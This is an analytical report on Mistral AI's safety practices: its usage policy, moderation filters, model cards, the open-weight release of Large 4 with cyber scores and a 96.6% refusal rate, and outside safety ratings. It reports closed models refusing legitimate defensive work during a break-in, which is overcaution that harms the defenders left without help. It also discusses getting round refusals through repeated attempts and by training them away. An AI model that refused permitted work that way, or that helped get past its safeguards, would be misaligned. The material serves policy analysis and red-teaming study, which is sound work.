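Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) took effect on 28 November 2025 and begins with three principles. One is "Be neutral", which Mistral explains only with the statement that "technology should be as neutral as possible". This could mean political neutrality, or that Mistral should not judge what people do with its models. The second reading fits Mensch's comparison of a language model to a programming language. It also fits the next principle, "Empower people", under which Mistral wants to minimise abuse but trusts users to choose controls that suit their priorities. The remaining principle is transparency about models, policies and enforcement.

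Mistral bans a long list of uses, including child sexual abuse material, fraud, threats and deliberate misinformation. The ban closest to catastrophic risk covers content about activities with a high risk of physical harm. Mistral's examples are "weapons development, military and warfare" and the running of energy, transport and water systems. The list has no separate entry for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though "weapons development" clearly includes them.

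The 2025 version of Mistral's usage policy had no specific rule against hacking, but the version dated 11 June 2026 does. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* quotes a clause that forbids users to compromise anyone's security, including by "creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities". In ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, the clause also forbids users to get around "AI safety filters". It is unclear when Mistral added the clause, because ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists only three changed sentences in the June update, none of them about hacking. In one of the three, Mistral replaced a promise to "investigate promptly" reports of violations with a promise to take the necessary measures "as soon as possible", and neither version sets a deadline.

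Most of the policy's rules apply to users rather than Mistral. The company commits to reporting child sexual abuse material and closing the account responsible, but for other violations it says only that it "may" suspend or close an account. Mistral does not promise to look for people seeking help with weapons, or to publish how often it enforces the rules. It does screen at least some activity on its own services. Its terms, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, let it use user data "flagged as part of our automated moderation" to enforce the policy and to train models.

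The policy covers only products that people reach through Mistral's own platform and apps. It excludes Mistral's open models and anything that runs on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require customers on Mistral's machines to follow the policy. For customers who use their own machines, Mistral AI (2026) offers recommendations and makes them "solely responsible" for the configuration. A practical reason for the exclusion is that Mistral often cannot see what these customers do. In older terms for models sold through cloud providers, Mistral AI told customers that it had "zero access" to their cloud infrastructure.

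Audio products are an exception. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) require customers to follow the usage policy when they use audio products through a cloud provider or reseller, perhaps because such products can imitate people's voices. So Mistral can, at least on paper, apply its rules to products running on machines it does not control when it thinks a product needs them.

| Where the model runs | Does the usage policy apply? | What Mistral can do about misuse |
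|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own apps and servers | Yes | Screen requests, suspend or close the account |
| A cloud partner's servers | No, except for audio products | Little directly, if it cannot see the requests |
| A customer's own servers | No, except for audio products | Little directly, beyond enforcing the contract |
| Wherever someone runs downloaded open weights | No | Almost nothing about existing copies |

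The exclusion of self-hosted models may explain how Mistral can ban "military and warfare" while listing NATO among its users. Read literally, the ban would stop an officer from drafting a supply plan in Mistral's chat app, but the policy doesn't cover a defence ministry that runs the same model on its own servers.

For open models, the licence replaces the policy. Mistral released Large 3, its December 2025 flagship, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use and modify the model for any purpose. The official model card, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, also prohibits uses that violate other people's rights. That could be read to cover most serious crimes, but the only example Mistral gives is intellectual property. Licence terms are also unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack.

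### The child-safety principles

Mistral makes much more detailed promises about child sexual abuse than about any catastrophic risk. In Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* it joins other companies in a set of principles organised with Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, and the group All Tech Is Human. The principles cover a model's whole life. Mistral promises to:

- remove abusive material from its training data and report it
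- test its models for the ability to produce such material, in a "structured, scalable and consistent" way, throughout development
- fix any problems before it hosts a model on its platforms
- release models in phases and watch for abuse before launching them broadly
- reassess the models it already hosts
- put a child-safety section in its model cards
- publish reports on its progress.

This is close to what a safety framework would contain, except that it lacks danger thresholds. Mistral evidently accepts, at least for child abuse, that a developer should look for a dangerous ability before release and act on what it finds. If criminals will test a model's limits "regardless", as Mistral writes, they will do so for malware and pathogens too, so the same argument applies to those harms. Mistral's view that developers should stress-test models themselves is therefore in tension with the idea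 that responsibility for misuse belongs mainly to users.

Mistral has kept the promises only in part, as far as its model cards show. The Large 3 card has no child-safety section. The principles page still contains an editor's placeholder, "[insert Thorn resource here]", where a link should be. This is trivial, but it suggests nobody at Mistral has read the page closely for some time. Mistral could still be testing its models and filtering its data, since neither would be visible from outside.

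### Moderation tools, refusals and security certificates

Mistral's first model, released in 2023, had no moderation mechanism, and Mensch defended the fact that the model would explain how to make a bomb. Mistral has since added two kinds of protection.

The first is a moderation service. A developer sends it a user's message or a model's answer, the service checks the text for harmful content, and the developer's software then blocks or allows it. ConductAtlas lists two such services among those available with Medium 3.5, a model from spring 2026. One checks single pieces of text, and the other checks whole conversations, because people can spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. In August 2026 Mistral also added Shieldstral 1.0 to its list of related models. Its name suggests that it is another safety filter, but ConductAtlas did not record what it does.

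Filters of this kind can help. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested a November 2024 model in French with a filter on its answers. *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* gives the combination an overall safety rating of "Very Good", the second highest of five grades. The test prompts covered several kinds of harm, including weapons that kill indiscriminately. But the rating is for the model and filter together, so developers can't use it to judge how the model would behave alone.

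The filter is a separate program, which is a problem for open weights. A company that downloads the model gets the filter's protection only if it installs the filter, and a criminal will leave it out.

The other protection is refusal training, which is part of the weights and so comes with every copy of the model. When Mistral released Large 4, it wrote that the model's "built-in guardrails" distinguish defensive security work from attacks, and reported that the model refused nearly all the malicious requests in the company's tests. This is a clear change from 2023, though a skilled user can still remove the refusals with further training. The two protections are therefore strongest on Mistral's own servers, where the company can run the filter itself and notice repeated attempts to get around the refusals.

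Mistral also has a SOC 2 Type II report and certification under the ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 standards, according to Europe Alternatives, a directory of European software. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor checks over a period of months whether a company's controls for protecting customers' data work. The ISO standards cover how a company manages information security and personal data. A bank choosing a supplier has good reason to ask for all three, but none of them involves testing the model's answers. A company could hold them all even if its model gave accurate instructions for making a nerve agent.

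The certificates relate to catastrophic risk only indirectly. Good information security makes it harder to steal the weights of an unreleased or private model, but this protection ends once Mistral publishes the weights.

### What the model cards contain

The Large 3 model card omits safety information it could have given the public: whether the model has dangerous capabilities, who outside the company tested it, and what risk remains after the safeguards. It lists three limitations: specialised reasoning models may do better at strict reasoning, models built for images may do better with images, and the model's size makes it hard to run efficiently. These are useful to customers who want good results, but none concerns misuse.

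The card's closest thing to safety advice is a recommendation to give agents as few tools as a task requires. Mistral's stated reason is that too many tools would overload the model, but this would also limit the damage if an agent did something unexpected. Most of the rest of the card covers what the model can do and how to install it.

Mistral AI's documentation page for the model, *Mistral Large 3* (2025), is only a few lines long. It now directs people to Large 4, because Mistral deprecated Large 3 on 31 October 2026 and no longer recommends it for new work.

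Mistral has published at least one more set of documents about Large 3, a zip file on the page *Mistral Large 3.0* in the AI governance section of its legal site. If the documents follow the standard form in the EU code of practice, they describe the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. Results of tests for dangerous capabilities would go in the separate Model Report.

The same page classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", without the words "with systemic risk" that the AI Act uses for the stricter category. The label is slightly ambiguous, because a systemic-risk model is also a general-purpose one, but Mistral probably means that Large 3 is below the threshold. That is plausible. The model card says Mistral trained it on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, each of which can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. With the 35% efficiency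 assumed earlier for Large 4:

3,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.05 × 10^18 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (1.05 × 10^18) ≈ 9.5 million seconds, or about 110 days

Large 3 would have needed more than three months of continuous training on all its chips to reach the threshold, about three times as long as Large 4. If Large 3 stayed below it, the code's safety chapter did not require Mistral to test the model for dangerous capabilities, so it is less surprising that the model card doesn't mention such tests.

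Mistral used to disclose less, omitting even the number of chips. For Medium 3, an earlier model, Stanford CRFM found no information about the hardware, the amount of computation, or the training data. It quoted Mistral's help pages: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Developers can limit a model's knowledge of weapons by leaving certain material out of the training data, but outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral does this.

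Nvidia hosts several Mistral models for developers to try and publishes its own model cards for them, but these cards fill few of these gaps. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* (2025) lists the training and testing data as "Undisclosed". NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026), which covers a model released in March 2026, lists how Mistral evaluated the model as "Undisclosed" and contains no safety results.

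The main public accounts of safety for Large 4 seem to be its two launch posts, which contain more than the Large 3 card. In the first, Mistral wrote that cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities were red teaming a version of the model with less moderation and greater cyber abilities before the release of the weights. This is serious outside testing, because testers who face fewer refusals can see more of what the model can do. Mistral did not name the authorities or publish a report of the findings.

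The posts also give scores for finding and reproducing software flaws. These are in effect dangerous-capability results, since an attacker could use the same abilities, but Mistral presents them as selling points. Neither post appears to report tests for biological or chemical weapons or for loss of control, or to explain what result would have led Mistral to keep the weights private. In the first post, Mistral promised further details about the model's architecture, benchmarks and later stages of training. At the end of October, the French trade publication LeMagIT remarked in *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) that the release of the weights revealed little about the model's strengths and flaws.

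Other developers publish more. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes how xAI tested a nearly finished version of the model for potential abuse, worrying tendencies and dual-use capabilities (those with both harmless and harmful uses). It also gives the results and the measures xAI took in response. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes safeguards meant to make the model refuse requests when answering them would make CBRN or cyber weapons easier to develop.

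A report like this gives outsiders specific claims to check, which the Large 3 card does not. Such a report can still be selective, and a company can publish one about an unsafe model.

### Who is responsible after release

According to ConductAtlas' *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, the model card for Mistral's Medium 3.5 states that "downstream deployers bear primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls". A deployer is an organisation that uses a model, for example in a product for its customers.

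There is good reason to doubt that Mistral wrote this sentence. ConductAtlas presents it as an excerpt, but a note on the same page says that the wording is a paraphrase and that the division of responsibility is "inferred" from what model cards usually contain. Later captures of the card describe specifications, prices, the licence and available services. ConductAtlas now lists two provisions for the document, down from 25, and labels its summary as written by a model and "not read by a person". A language model may have generated the sentence because it sounded plausible for a model card. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* has similar wording that calls for additional testing before deployment, but this is NVIDIA's standard text.

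The sentence describes how Mistral operates, whoever wrote it. The usage policy does not cover open models or other people's infrastructure, the contract terms leave configuration to the customer, and Mensch said in 2023 that application developers should make their products safe.

This arrangement is sensible for many harms, because the deployer knows how the model will be used and can add suitable controls. A hospital can restrict its assistant's topics, keep records and have a nurse review the answers. Many customers also chose Mistral because they did not want a supplier watching them. Strict rules set by the developer can also get in the way of useful work. Mistral gives the example of a security team that has to reproduce a flaw to repair it. A closed model may refuse to help, or the provider may withdraw access in the middle of an attack. A team that runs Large 4 on its own servers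 can set its own policy and doesn't risk a provider withdrawing access.

The arrangement works much less well for dangers that come from the model's knowledge, as became clear in the debate over the AI Act. Testing whether Large 4 could help someone make a pathogen would probably require a trial comparing novices with and without access to the model, and very few deployers could conduct one. Even running the model takes a lot of hardware. Mistral suggests a server with eight H200 chips for Large 3, and Large 4 has about one and a half times as many parameters.

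Deployers could still manage the remaining risk if Mistral told them what it had tested and what it had found. For example, a company deciding whether to connect Large 3 to its internal systems would want to know how often the model follows malicious instructions hidden in a document, but the public model card doesn't include this information. Business customers may learn more privately, since firms that build on a model can request documentation under the EU code, but someone who just downloads the weights may not know to ask.

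This division of labour is hardest to apply to deliberate misuse, because someone who downloads Large 3 to write malware is also a deployer and would be responsible for adding the safeguards meant to prevent it.

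## Mistral Large 4: releasing a strong cyber model as open weights

Mistral leaves most safety controls to the people who deploy its models. In October 2026 it did the same with Large 4, the strongest model it had made. Large 4 has an obvious dangerous use because it is good at finding software flaws, which both attackers and defenders look for.

### From preview to open weights

On 6 October Mistral opened a public preview, in which customers used the model on Mistral's servers and the company could moderate their requests. Meanwhile the outside red team, which included state authorities, worked with the less moderated version. On 29 October Mistral published the weights for anyone to download.

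The published model was better than the preview. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for approaches that work. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that program by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28% to 41%. The released model also uses 52 billion parameters at a time, up from 49 billion, which barely changes the earlier estimate of its training compute. A compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. These are far beyond a home computer, but a small company or a criminal group could rent them.

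Mistral took two sensible precautions. The preview gave it three weeks to watch how people used the model while the company could still withdraw it. Mistral also tested a less moderated version, which is closer to what a user has after removing the refusals.

The timetable made both precautions less useful. Mistral promised on the first day of the preview that the weights would follow by the end of the month, and Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, gave the date as 27 October. If the red teaming had found something alarming, Mistral could not have acted on it without breaking that public promise. The model also kept changing during the tests. Mistral does not seem to have said whether the red team tested the final version, and anyone who tested only the early October version tested a weaker model.

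### What the cyber scores measure

CyberGym-E2E tests whether a model can reproduce a real memory-handling error in open-source C or C++ software and then patch it. Mistral reported that the preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused to do the task. Large 4 ranked first partly because it attempted the task, so the result does not show how well the two closed models would have done if they had attempted it too.

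The released version scored 79% on what appears to be the same test, according to Stanciuc. The small drop may be due to chance or to stricter refusals.

Large 4 also solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. These exercises are designed to be solvable, whereas real software may have no flaw worth finding. Cybench has also been public since 2024, so some solutions may have been in the training data.

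The broadest measure is the Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares AI models. It combines several tests, including CyberGym-E2E, that measure whether a model can find flaws in a codebase, prove they are real and repair them without breaking anything else. Large 4 scored 51%. LeMagIT concluded that Artificial Analysis's tests support Mistral's claims about the model's cyber abilities.

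*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, calling Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding." But in the chart Mistral published the same day, two other open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%), beat it on the Cyber Index.

None of these tests involves a complete attack. Shutting down a power grid takes much more than finding a flaw in a program, so a high score does not mean that Large 4 could do it. But attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw and showing that it is real, and only the last step, patching the flaw, is purely defensive. Ortiz reports that Mistral claimed strength in both offensive and defensive work at the launch.

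### The 96.6% refusal rate

The main safety figure in the release post is Large 4's average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cyber requests, up from about 95% for the preview. Mistral calls this the highest rate it has measured among open models. It reports 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, 84% for Google's Gemma-4-31B and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The comparison leaves out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the two open models that beat Large 4 on the Cyber Index.

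Mistral took the requests from the cyber-related parts of three public tests. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT consist of harmful requests to a chatbot. In AgentHarm, the model gets tools and requests to carry out harmful tasks that take several steps, which is closer to how a serious attacker would use Large 4.

Combining the three could hide a weakness on the agent tasks, which matter most. If the three count equally, a model that refused every chatbot request but only 90% of the agent tasks would still average about 96.7%.

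The average also doesn't show how harmful the answers were in the other 3.4% of cases. The model may have given a vague answer to a mild request, or it may have written working attack code. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, who test models for the data company Scale AI, describe a better way of scoring in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026). Their graders first judge how harmful the request was, without looking at the answer. Then they judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Working code brings a user closer than an explanation does, because the user still has to find a target but no longer has to write the code.

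An attacker can also ask more than once. Suppose every attempt had a separate 3.4% chance of getting an answer. The chance of at least one answer in 20 attempts would be:

1 − 0.966^20 ≈ 0.50

Real attempts are not independent like this. The model may refuse some requests every time and answer others every time, in which case repeating a request would help much less. Mistral's average does not show whether this happens.

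The choice of requests also makes a large difference. In September 2026, before Large 4 came out, Scale AI tested six models with 1,849 human-written requests, using 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An open-weight model did worst, giving harmful and usable answers to 44% of the requests. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. Large 4's 3.4% isn't comparable with these figures, because Scale AI's requests were different and probably harder. A test like Scale AI's would show whether Large 4 still refuses when people try to get around its refusals.

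A good cyber model must help with legitimate requests as well as refuse malicious ones, and Large 4 seems to do both. Oathout and colleagues count a refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, because most people who ask an AI model for security help are developers, students and defenders. Large 4 refuses nearly all the plainly malicious requests in its tests and still does well on defensive tasks that some closed models refuse. That is a real achievement if it holds up in harder tests.

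The figure does not cover CBRN weapons or loss of control, which concerns what an agent does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Even a perfect score on AgentHarm would show only that the model refuses harmful requests, not whether it evades oversight while carrying out harmless ones.

### What the October tests found

Mistral acknowledged a danger when it released the weights. In *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак*, a summary of the announcement, Antipov (2026) reports that the developers had noticed Large 4 could potentially help people carry out real attacks. In the requests they monitored, however, the model refused to attack live targets. Mistral said it would keep improving the guardrails.

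This is the closest thing to a published finding from the October testing, but it omits how much the model would help and whether it would help novices or only experts. It is also unclear whether the observation came from the red team or from ordinary monitoring of the preview. A comparison of what people of a given skill level can do with and without the model would be more useful.

The other testing information Mistral has made public concerns the model's usefulness. Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026), reported that testing with governments and corporate users had helped improve the model's performance. The release post quotes the American contractor Booz Allen, which found that Large 4 matched other leading cyber models at detecting flaws in source code. This result comes from outside Mistral, but it is part of an endorsement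 in a launch announcement.

Some of the most thorough testing may have come too late to affect the decision to release the model. LeMagIT reported the day after the release that Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, intended to test the model in depth. The company also had early access to a specialised version for penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), vulnerability analysis and incident response, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026).

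Mistral does not appear to have published the red team's results or any CBRN evaluation of Large 4. Safety tests by governments or independent laboratories are harder to rule out. The state authorities that took part in October may well have written reports, but it is unclear whether any has released one. Artificial Analysis is independent of Mistral, but its index measures the model's capabilities, not the safety of releasing it.

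Eleven days after releasing Large 4, Mistral signed the Paris declaration, which commits it to publishing the non-sensitive findings of its evaluations, and Large 4's are the obvious ones to publish first.

### Mistral's case for open weights

Mistral begins its argument with closed models' refusals. A safety filter may fail to distinguish reproducing a flaw to repair it from preparing an attack. The near-zero scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra show that this problem is real.

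After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with the help of two of Anthropic's models, Opus and Fable. Nolan reports that the models refused much of the work because of their guardrails, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A refusal during a break-in gives the attacker more time. In August, David Bianco of Cisco's security research group, Talos, similarly argued in *Sorry, I can't help with that* (2026) that defenders need to be able to adjust the guardrails of their AI tools themselves to keep their advantage.

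Mistral also argues that open weights protect companies from losing access to a model. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Ortiz that companies cannot afford to depend on a model that "might disappear one day, or might be too limited". In June, the American directive forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. A company that has downloaded Large 4 does not face this risk, and Stock told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access".

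This is a strong argument for letting defenders hold a copy of the weights, but it does not follow that everyone should have one. Mistral could have given the weights to banks, hospitals and governments under contract, as companies do with other sensitive software, and those customers could have run the model on their own machines and set their own rules. But small security teams, academics and volunteers who maintain open-source software might not have qualified, and they protect a lot of the software that everyone else uses. The choice between the two kinds of release probably depends mainly on how much importance to give these groups.

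Mistral also argues that attackers increasingly get past the filters of closed models, so refusals mostly hinder defenders. This is partly true, but Scale AI's results suggest that the filters still block many harmful requests. The best closed models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests written to get past their filters, although these were single requests and a persistent attacker would presumably do better. A provider can also notice repeated attempts and close the account.

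Finally, open weights let outsiders inspect a model. Ortiz points out that users can test it themselves before they rely on it, and Mistral promotes Large 4 as "auditable". Researchers can run tests on downloaded weights that a company would never allow on its servers. But inspecting a trillion weights does not reveal everything a model might do, and Mistral's own sales pitch depends on that limit. Stock warned that somebody could adjust a Chinese open model so that it leaks a company's secrets. If inspection reliably caught such changes, customers could check the Chinese models for themselves and would not need to trust the developer.

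### What Mistral gave up by publishing

The basic objection to the release is that Mistral cannot take the weights back. Mistral has promised to keep improving the guardrails, and a better version will protect people who use its servers or choose to update. But someone who downloaded the model on 29 October to misuse it has no reason to replace it with one that refuses more.

Such a person can also train the refusals away, after which the 96.6% figure no longer applies. Training a model of this size takes expertise and a lot of hardware, so most petty criminals could not do it. But it only has to be done once, because whoever succeeds can publish the altered model for everyone else.

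Mistral also cannot monitor how people use the model once they have downloaded it. It knows that the preview refused attempts to attack live targets only because it was monitoring requests. It would not know if someone removed the refusals from a downloaded copy and used it to help with such attacks.

Mistral's treatment of its specialised version suggests that it takes these points seriously. Antipov reports that only vetted corporate partners will get that version, and that they may test only their own systems or those whose owners have expressly agreed. Mistral evidently thinks that a cyber model with fewer restrictions should not go to everybody. But a person with the public weights can make something similar by removing the refusals, so the vetting restricts access only to whatever extra skill Mistral has trained into the specialised version. The two-part arrangement makes sense if that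 extra skill is large, but if it is small, Mistral is vetting customers for something they could largely have downloaded.

The licence could restore a little of Mistral's control over the model. People may modify the model and use it commercially, but companies need a separate agreement with Mistral to offer it to others as a hosted service. This requirement is presumably meant to protect Mistral's own sales, but Mistral could also use the agreements to make hosts screen requests and report misuse, as it does on its own platform. That would cover attackers who cannot run the model themselves, though not those using private copies.

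### Marginal risk and the other open models

All these objections apply to any open-weight model, including those already online before Large 4. Judging this release requires asking how much danger it added, or its marginal risk. If an attacker could have used a Chinese model just as well, keeping Large 4's weights private would have prevented very little.

Four of the main alternatives are Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's models and Xiaomi's MiMo. The table combines the figures Mistral published with those Stanciuc reported. A dash means neither gave a figure.

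| Open-weight model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E | Refusal of malicious cyber requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 76% | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | 79% | – |
| **Mistral Large 4** | 51% | 79% | 97% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 74% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | – | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 29% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | – | 51% |

On these figures, Large 4 added little to the danger of cyberattacks. Attackers could already download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a strong cyber model that scores higher overall, or use DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refuses only about half of malicious requests even without tampering. Open models about as intelligent as the Large 4 preview were also cheaper. Artificial Analysis found that they did a task for less than a quarter of the price, Nolan reports, though Mistral has since made Large 4 more efficient.

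Large 4 would look like a much bigger step if GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were the only alternatives, since it scores 15 and 10 points higher than them, respectively, on the index. Even that comparison is uncertain, because a model can score low by refusing tasks it is able to do, as the closed models did. GLM-5.3 scored 29% on CyberGym-E2E while its sibling GLM-5.3 Flash scored 74%, and a gap that large between related models is hard to explain by skill alone. If refusals explain the gap, GLM-5.3 would be much more capable than its score indicates once an attacker removed them.

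A well-known weakness of the marginal-risk argument is that every developer can use it. If Mistral justifies a release by pointing to DeepSeek, DeepSeek can justify its next model by pointing to Mistral. Each step may be small, but together they steadily increase the capabilities of the models an anonymous person can download. Mistral's defence is sound for this one release but would be much less sound as a general policy. It is also hard to reconcile with the company's advertising, because it would fail if Large 4 really were the best open model for cyber work, as Stock said.

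Defenders already had alternatives too, which limits the benefit of releasing Large 4. Three months before it was available, Hugging Face's staff found an open model that would help them. But many defenders will not or cannot use Chinese models. A defence ministry or a bank may have rules against them, and Stock told Nolan that the models might also become subject to export controls. A capable European model therefore gives some defenders a tool they did not have, while criminals, who have no such rules, gain another model of a kind they already had. This is a better argument for releasing Large 4 than the ones Mistral usually makes, and given the evidence about cyberattacks, it probably makes the release defensible.

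There is no similar comparison for CBRN weapons. A model's cyber scores don't reliably show how much it can help with pathogens or nerve agents, so a model that ranks third in a table about software flaws could still be the most helpful downloadable model for someone trying to make a biological weapon. To make that comparison, Mistral would have to test Large 4 and the Chinese models on the same questions, with their refusals removed.

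## How outside raters grade Mistral

Mistral publishes little about its safety work, so outside raters have little evidence to judge it by. Three organisations have graded the company anyway, and all gave it low marks: the Future of Life Institute, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models and SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk.

Mistral received its harshest and most recent rating in July 2026, when it came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, with an F and 0.33 points. Anthropic came first with a C+ and 2.66 points. This was Mistral's first appearance in the index, according to *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, an AFP report published by eNCA.

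### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. They use company documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey, which they emailed to the companies on 20 April 2026. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the domains they know about. The panel includes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing.

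Each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters, without a set formula. The institute then averages the reviewers' grades, first within each domain and then across all six. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, a D-minus 0.7 and an F 0. The table compares Mistral with Anthropic and with two Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which, like Mistral, publish the weights of their best models.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Mistral |
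|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | F | F | **F** |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C- | D- | **F** |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | D- | F | **F** |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | F | F | **F** |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | F | F | **F** |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | D | D- | **D-** |
| Overall score | 37 | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.47 | **0.33** |

Mistral's overall score shows that the reviewers agreed less than its column of Fs suggests. Its average of 0.33 across six domains equals 1.98 points in total. The D-minus in information sharing contributed at least 0.7 but less than 1.0 of those points, because the institute rounds grades down. The remaining 1.0 to 1.3 points came from domains where Mistral's final grade was an F, so at least one reviewer must have graded it higher there. Individual grades are confidential. In the safety-frameworks domain, companies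 without a framework got a little credit for signing other commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these as "generic".

Mistral ranks last of the nine companies in the index, but many smaller developers have no grade, so it may not be last in the industry. The institute chooses companies mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard, but it also wants at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European company included.

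### What counted against Mistral

For risk assessment, the institute examined Large 3, Mistral's flagship model at the time, and mostly listed things it could not find. It found no mention of tests for help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation or scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes). It also found no description of elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools or removing its refusals). It did not find any outside testing before release, or rewards for people who report dangerous behaviour.

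Mistral shares two other gaps with all the other companies reviewed. For the model under review, no company reported a human uplift trial, which would compare what people can do with and without the model's help. No company reported an independent review of its own safety evaluations either.

Mistral's cyber scores for Large 4 may earn it little credit in a future edition of the Future of Life Institute's ratings. When Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, the institute noted the figure but added that it was unrelated to risk assessment.

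Four of the nine indicators under current harms are sets of automated safety tests. Large 3 had the worst average on all four among models from the eight companies with results. The institute also recorded that anyone can download and retrain Large 3, which has nothing built in to protect its safeguards. The institute could find no watermarking of Mistral's text or images. Mistral trains on users' conversations by default, except for business accounts and paid developer access.

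The only safety incident on Mistral's list is a theft in May 2026, when a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of the company's source code and training data and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. OpenAI's list includes lawsuits over users' deaths, though OpenAI also has far more users. The theft still has some bearing on catastrophic risk, because a company whose source code can be stolen might also have the weights of an unpublished model stolen, including one it had decided not to release.

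Another indicator covers military work. Mistral has contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg, and a partnership with Helsing, a European maker of strike drones. Defence brings in 10 to 15% of its revenue. In May 2026, Mensch said, "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," arguing that a defence ministry has more legitimacy to make them than a supplier does. He accepted that Mistral is responsible for choosing its customers, and indicated that its smaller models could go into drones and autonomous weapons. It is unclear how military work affected Mistral's grade, because the reviewers explicitly weighed it only in Anthropic's case.

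Six companies got an F in existential safety, and none did better than a D+. This domain covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, how it monitors the models its own staff use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. Reviewers found "little credible strategy" or little sign of engagement with the subject at Mistral and four other companies.

Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai all got an F on governance, though the reviewers disagreed about how to judge companies that had disclosed so little. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies.

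Mistral's D-minus was for information sharing. It does not publish its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) or a specification of how the models should behave. The institute concluded that Mistral had been the most dismissive of frontier risk among the nine companies. But Mistral has signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code of practice, which this domain also covers, and that may be why it did not get another F.

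### What an F can establish

The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice. But its grading scale blurs that distinction by defining an F in risk assessment as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." The evidence shows only that Mistral had published no credible assessment of Large 3, not that it had made none, let alone that serious harm was uncontrolled.

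The institute's advice to Mistral also shows how much of the grade depends on what the company publishes and says. The institute recommends that Mistral publish a safety framework and its governance structure, that its leaders engage seriously with existential safety, and that its models do better on safety tests. Only the last requires changing a model. Writing a framework might well change how a company behaves, but Mistral could probably raise its grade somewhat without making anything safer.

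Companies could use the survey to fill gaps in the public record. Google DeepMind and Meta used it to describe whistleblowing policies they had not fully published, and the reviewers gave them credit. Mistral did not answer. "We reached out many, many times," Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer either.

Z.ai answered the institute's questions and still got an F in risk assessment, having reported that it commissioned no outside testing before release. A company with nothing to report therefore gains little by answering. Mistral did not answer, which is some evidence that it had little to report, but a company that rejected the whole exercise would not have answered either.

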